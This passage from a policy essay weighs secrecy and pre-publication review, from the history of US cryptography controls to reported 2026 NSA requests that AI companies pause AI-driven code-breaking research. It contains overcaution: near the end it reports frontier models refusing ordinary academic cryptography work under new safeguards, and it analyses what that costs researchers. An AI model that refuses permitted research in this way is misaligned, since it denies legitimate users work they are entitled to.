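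Scarce computing power should also slow followers, though perhaps less than expected. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its much rougher estimate for GPT-5, from August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. Yet the two models score 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, with overlapping margins of error. Moonshot seems to have caught up in less than six months with about a tenth of the computing power. Training such a model still takes thousands of chips, so a small criminal group would struggle to train its own, but it could wait for a follower to publish the weights.

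The best evidence that secrecy works may be hidden, because leading developers keep many of their efficiency gains to themselves and outsiders can't count the ones that rivals have failed to find. Outsiders learn of a rediscovery only when someone announces it, so the available evidence is biased towards short delays, and some secrets may well last for years.

Even so, attackers can gain a dangerous ability while the method a company used to produce it stays secret. The leaders' secret methods, experienced staff and larger clusters together keep them only months ahead of models that anyone can download. A rival can also reach the same ability by a different route, as DeepSeek may have done with R1.

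## Who may hold research back, and at what cost?

A US national laboratory can hold back a paper because the author works there and the laboratory's contract with the Department of Energy requires review before publication. An AI company can also hold back its own employees' papers. It is much less clear when a government may hold back the work of a private company, or of a professor who has never handled classified information. Supporters of pre-publication review usually want an outside body to decide the hardest cases, while supporters of open research expect such a body to hold back too much for too long. People who would control models instead of papers hope to avoid this problem, because a government can restrict a product more easily than an idea.

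Most of the evidence comes from cryptography, where the US government has twice tried to review what outsiders publish. Cryptographers design codes and try to break them. For most codes, nobody can prove that an attack is impossible, so people trust a code only after many experts have failed to break it. The National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, so a published result can help it with one job and hinder it in the other.

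### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The following July Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, sent a warning to the engineering society that was publishing much of the new work. He said that presenting it at international conferences might violate ITAR, the arms export rules, which then covered encryption. Hellman still presented two students' papers at a conference that October. He did so himself because Stanford's lawyers thought a tenured professor would be easier to defend.

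The government had firmer authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the applicant to keep it secret. This applies even to private inventors who used their own money. They can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but they risk up to two years in prison if they disclose the invention.

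In 1978 the patent office issued two secrecy orders that soon became public. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other a cheap voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. Davida's chancellor protested, Nicolai went to the press, and the government withdrew both orders within the year.

A later secrecy order was even less suited to academic work. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the patent office told three researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel to keep secret a method for proving identity without revealing a password. They had already presented it at conferences in several countries. The patent office withdrew the order within days, reportedly after the NSA intervened. Neither the Invention Secrecy Act nor Japan's newer patent secrecy system affects people who publish without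 applying for a patent.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted an arrangement that covered papers as well, and he took the unusual step of arguing for it in public. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought together academics and the NSA's top lawyer in the Public Cryptography Study Group. The group considered a law that would make review compulsory, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts, and the agency would reply promptly with any objections and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. If an author and the agency disagreed, an advisory committee could give its opinion, but the author would still be free to publish.

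Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent. He thought the NSA hadn't shown that open research was doing harm, and that even voluntary restraint would damage the field.

Many cryptographers never sent the NSA anything to review, and the agency asked for changes to few of the papers it did see. In one known case, in 1989, Xerox asked the agency about a paper on two new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agency asked Xerox not to publish the paper, and Xerox agreed. But other experts already had copies, and one of them passed the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it online.

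The voluntary review placed little burden on authors, but it is hard to tell whether it protected much, since outsiders can't know which foreign messages a published paper stopped the NSA from reading. The benefits of open research are easier to see, and include the encryption behind online banking and shopping. If the agency had kept public-key cryptography secret in the 1970s, everyone else would have waited longer for these services.

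### What the courts decided about encryption code

A prior restraint is an order that stops someone from publishing, as opposed to punishing them afterwards. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that ITAR was unconstitutional to the extent that it required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The government kept the rules anyway, and two academics challenged them in the 1990s.

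Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued. A district judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. By then the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption controls, but in May 1999 a federal appeals panel reached the same conclusion about Commerce's rules, by two votes to one.

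The panel applied a test from a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that test, officials who license speech must decide within a short fixed time, a court must be able to review their decision quickly, and the officials must go to court to justify the restriction. The encryption rules failed all three requirements. Officials normally had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but there was no deadline after a referral, and an applicant couldn't ask a court to review a refusal.

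This ruling never became a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before they had reheard it. Bernstein continued his challenge, but a judge dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it didn't intend to enforce the remaining rules against him.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook containing code, but required a licence for the electronic versions. He lost in the district court in 1998 because the judge held that code mostly performs tasks rather than expressing ideas. In April 2000 an appeals court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider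 what the code can do, and that national security might outweigh the right to publish it. The court sent the case back because the rules had changed, so no judge went on to decide whether the old rules had been lawful.

Junger's case therefore established, at least in his part of the country, that source code is protected speech. Neither case finally settled how dangerous code must be before the government can stop its publication, and neither involved machine-readable programs or model weights. A paper describing a mathematical attack should have a stronger claim to protection than code, since it is ordinary scientific writing. The Dutch courts never finally decided a similar question, whether a bird flu researcher had needed an export licence for his paper.

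In March 1979 the US government got a federal judge to temporarily bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The article drew on unclassified sources, but the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret no matter who produces it. About six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. So a judge might accept a restraint if the danger is very serious and Congress has passed a law about it, but Congress has passed no comparable law for weaknesses in codes.

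### The NSA's requests to AI companies in 2026

The second attempt began privately in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the codes protecting internet traffic had mathematical weaknesses. The companies confirmed this, without naming the codes, in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said they had promptly told the US government and had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

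The earlier talks are known only from unnamed sources. They started in the summer, according to the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

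Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Google had effectively stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

A few days before the government's December warning, Anthropic published a different cryptographic result. It concerned lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum codes, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government. Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, though they lowered its long-term confidence in some lattices. This was a form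 of pre-publication review, and because the research was then published, other cryptographers could check it.

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some codes in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum codes. It listed older methods to remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but didn't say that anyone had weakened them. Reuters reported that the price of bitcoin fell sharply and that Google and Mozilla brought forward their own moves to stronger encryption.

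Over the next two days, newspapers reported the request for a pause. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) recounts one version in which the NSA had also asked the companies to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency.

The joint statement followed on 5 December. The companies confirmed that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They said they were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement didn't mention a pause. The White House shared it, along with a message from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential.

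On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering three further measures:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- limits on how far commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in codes
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result

The sources said the NSA had shared the proposed rules with the companies. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be legally binding, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. VandeHei added the same day that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but gave no names or dates that would let outsiders check his account.

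On 8 December, the NSA responded in a statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). Such a request would not necessarily contradict its statement, since a pause in one field needn't slow AI as a whole.

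By then Anthropic had also changed its usage policy. As Grubbs quotes it, the policy now forbids customers from using Claude to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that cryptography depends on. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code. The new rules resemble the NSA's reported proposal for commercial users, but neither Anthropic nor the NSA has said that the agency asked for them.

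### Support for government control

Some company leaders want the government to decide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue". He thought the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further two days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that he wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would bar private companies from AI designed to break encryption and let officials halt the release of any frontier model they consider too dangerous. He told CNBC that, for the most powerful AI of 2029 or 2030, "maybe that compute should be in a national lab". In July, Stan (2026) had reported in *Brad Smith* his complaint that Washington was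 regulating AI without transparent rules, so his proposal is partly an attempt to replace private requests with a law that everyone can read.

Officials have a reasonable case for pausing research instead of only holding back publication. A company may not know which foreign governments are trying to steal its work, or which military systems still depend on a weak code, and the NSA probably knows much more about both. If the company's security is poor, a discovery could reach a hostile government before defenders can act on it. A pause prevents this because there is nothing to steal, whereas a hold on publication leaves the dangerous result on the company's computers.

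Replacing a weak code also takes far longer than fixing a browser. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum codes, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. If an attack had been published in December 2026, most of the internet would have been unprepared for it.

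That timetable also makes secrecy less useful. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so others may well find them too. In the previous section's simple model of delay, the head start can't exceed the average time until rediscovery, however long the hold. No plausible hold could last until 2035. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and keeping an attack secret does nothing to protect those messages. The public warning on 2 December could well help more than any pause, because it gave organisations a reason to replace the codes early.

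### Objections and costs

The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement while withholding their own methods. So the companies accept delaying publication but don't publicly endorse slowing the research. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" because foreign companies would do the work that Americans couldn't.

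One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The delay is about two-thirds of that lead, or a quarter of the eight-month lead that US government testers estimated over one Chinese model in April. Neither fraction measures the damage well, because American models can keep improving while their developers avoid one subject, and a Chinese developer would still have to look for the weakness.

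Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is more worried about defence. He argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that if fewer people can look for weaknesses, American consumers, companies and the government will be more exposed to attack.

He also gives reasons to doubt that the NSA should judge what gets published. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, encryption hardware whose keys the government would hold in reserve. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the administration later gave up the plan. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys. The standards agency later withdrew the standard. If the NSA saw every important finding first,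 it could be tempted to delay a warning about a weakness it wanted to use.

Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, considers the safety concerns legitimate but fears that broad restrictions would be catastrophic for public research. He argues that engineers replacing weak codes need AI to find vulnerable systems and test alternatives, and that safeguards might block them when they need it most. He expects Google and other large firms to negotiate exceptions that small companies and independent researchers won't get. Students and professors may go abroad, or join AI companies and stop publishing.

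Colleagues told Grubbs that by 8 December frontier models were refusing ordinary academic work that they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that its new safeguards may block legitimate research, including on the design of new codes and in number theory. The safeguards apply even to members of its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals and independent researchers fewer restrictions on other work.

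Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, or six in 100,000. But very few users are cryptographers. If one session in 10,000 involved cryptographic research, the safeguard could affect up to 60% of those sessions. A better measure would be the share of legitimate cryptography requests that the safeguard blocks, which Grubbs doesn't report.

The proposed clearances could burden people the most. Reuters reports that American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, who might need exemptions or have to leave key projects. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

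### How the requests differ from laboratory review

The NSA's requests would affect research less if they worked more like the laboratories' checks. The two differ on five points, though not every difference reflects good practice at the laboratories.

| | Review at a US national laboratory | NSA requests to AI companies, as of 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Classification guides, control lists and the Risk Matrix, though the red tables aren't public | None published; the NSA has reportedly shared proposed rules with companies |
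| Legal authority | Statutes, and Department of Energy orders written into the laboratory's contract | Unclear |
| Time limit | No general deadline, but special markings on red manuscripts end on release | None reported |
| Appeal | Staff can formally challenge a classification; laboratory experts decide matrix colours | None reported |
| Public record | Published orders and occasional inspections, but no regular count of holds | The companies' statement; the NSA hasn't said whether it asked for a pause |

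The largest difference is legal authority. The government pays for the laboratories' research, and their scientists know about the checks when they take the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement in the case of Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency officer who had agreed to submit his writing for review but published a book without doing so. The court let the government take his profits from the book, even though the government hadn't accused him of revealing secrets in it.

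Researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic haven't generally made such a promise to the government. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the NSA as having directed the companies to limit their research, which is stronger than Reuters' account of a request, and notes that the agency's authority to impose restrictions is unclear. The laws already on the books would help it only in part:

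- The Invention Secrecy Act applies only if a company seeks a patent, and few companies would want one on a way to break the internet's codes.
- The government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, controls or paid for. A company's own mathematics doesn't qualify, but a joint project with the NSA might.
- Export rules list technology for defeating encryption, so a company might need a licence to share an unpublished attack with a foreign employee. If it published the mathematics, the paper would normally fall outside the rules.

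The last of these would have a perverse effect, because the company could face more legal trouble for holding a finding back than for publishing it.

Requiring security clearances could solve the NSA's problem. People who get access to the most sensitive secrets usually have to sign an agreement to submit related writing for review, even after they leave. AI researchers who needed such a clearance to work on cryptography would be in much the same position as Snepp. Smith's suggestion to move the most powerful computers to a national laboratory would go further, because the laboratory's existing review would then apply. Either measure would give the government clearer authority, but not over cryptographers working abroad.

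A company can agree to a request voluntarily, and the First Amendment doesn't stop it from withholding its own papers. But a company may feel pressured to agree. One that remembers the Commerce Department's June order, which led Anthropic to switch off two models, might not want to refuse the NSA. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that a state commission with no power to ban books had still censored them unlawfully by sending distributors warnings that they felt they had to obey. Someone who challenged the NSA's request would need to show similar pressure, which would be difficult if the company insisted that it had agreed willingly.

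The lack of a deadline matters more for a pause than for most laboratory reviews, because a laboratory scientist whose paper is under review can usually continue the research, while the companies have reportedly stopped theirs. The pause could end once the companies have secured their findings, if the NSA's aim is to protect them from spies, but it could last for years if the aim is to wait until the world has replaced its codes. The agency hasn't published its aim, so outsiders can't tell when the pause should end.

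The voluntary system of 1981 handled appeals better, because an author who disagreed with the NSA could get a second opinion and then publish anyway. A compulsory system would need a stronger appeals process. Under the test in Bernstein's case, the government would have to go to court quickly and prove that the restriction was necessary. Its evidence would probably be secret, and the researchers' lawyers might need clearances to see it. An academic who can no longer use Claude for cryptography has even less recourse, because the decision belongs to a private company whose exemption programme doesn't cover that work.

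The public record on the laboratories is also thin, but an inspector general could count the papers Los Alamos had sent to the Pentagon's review office. No such count exists for the 2026 episode. Anthropic and OpenAI have also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, perhaps for good reasons. Those dates would show how quickly one company rediscovered what the other already knew, which is the best available clue to how long holding the findings back could help.
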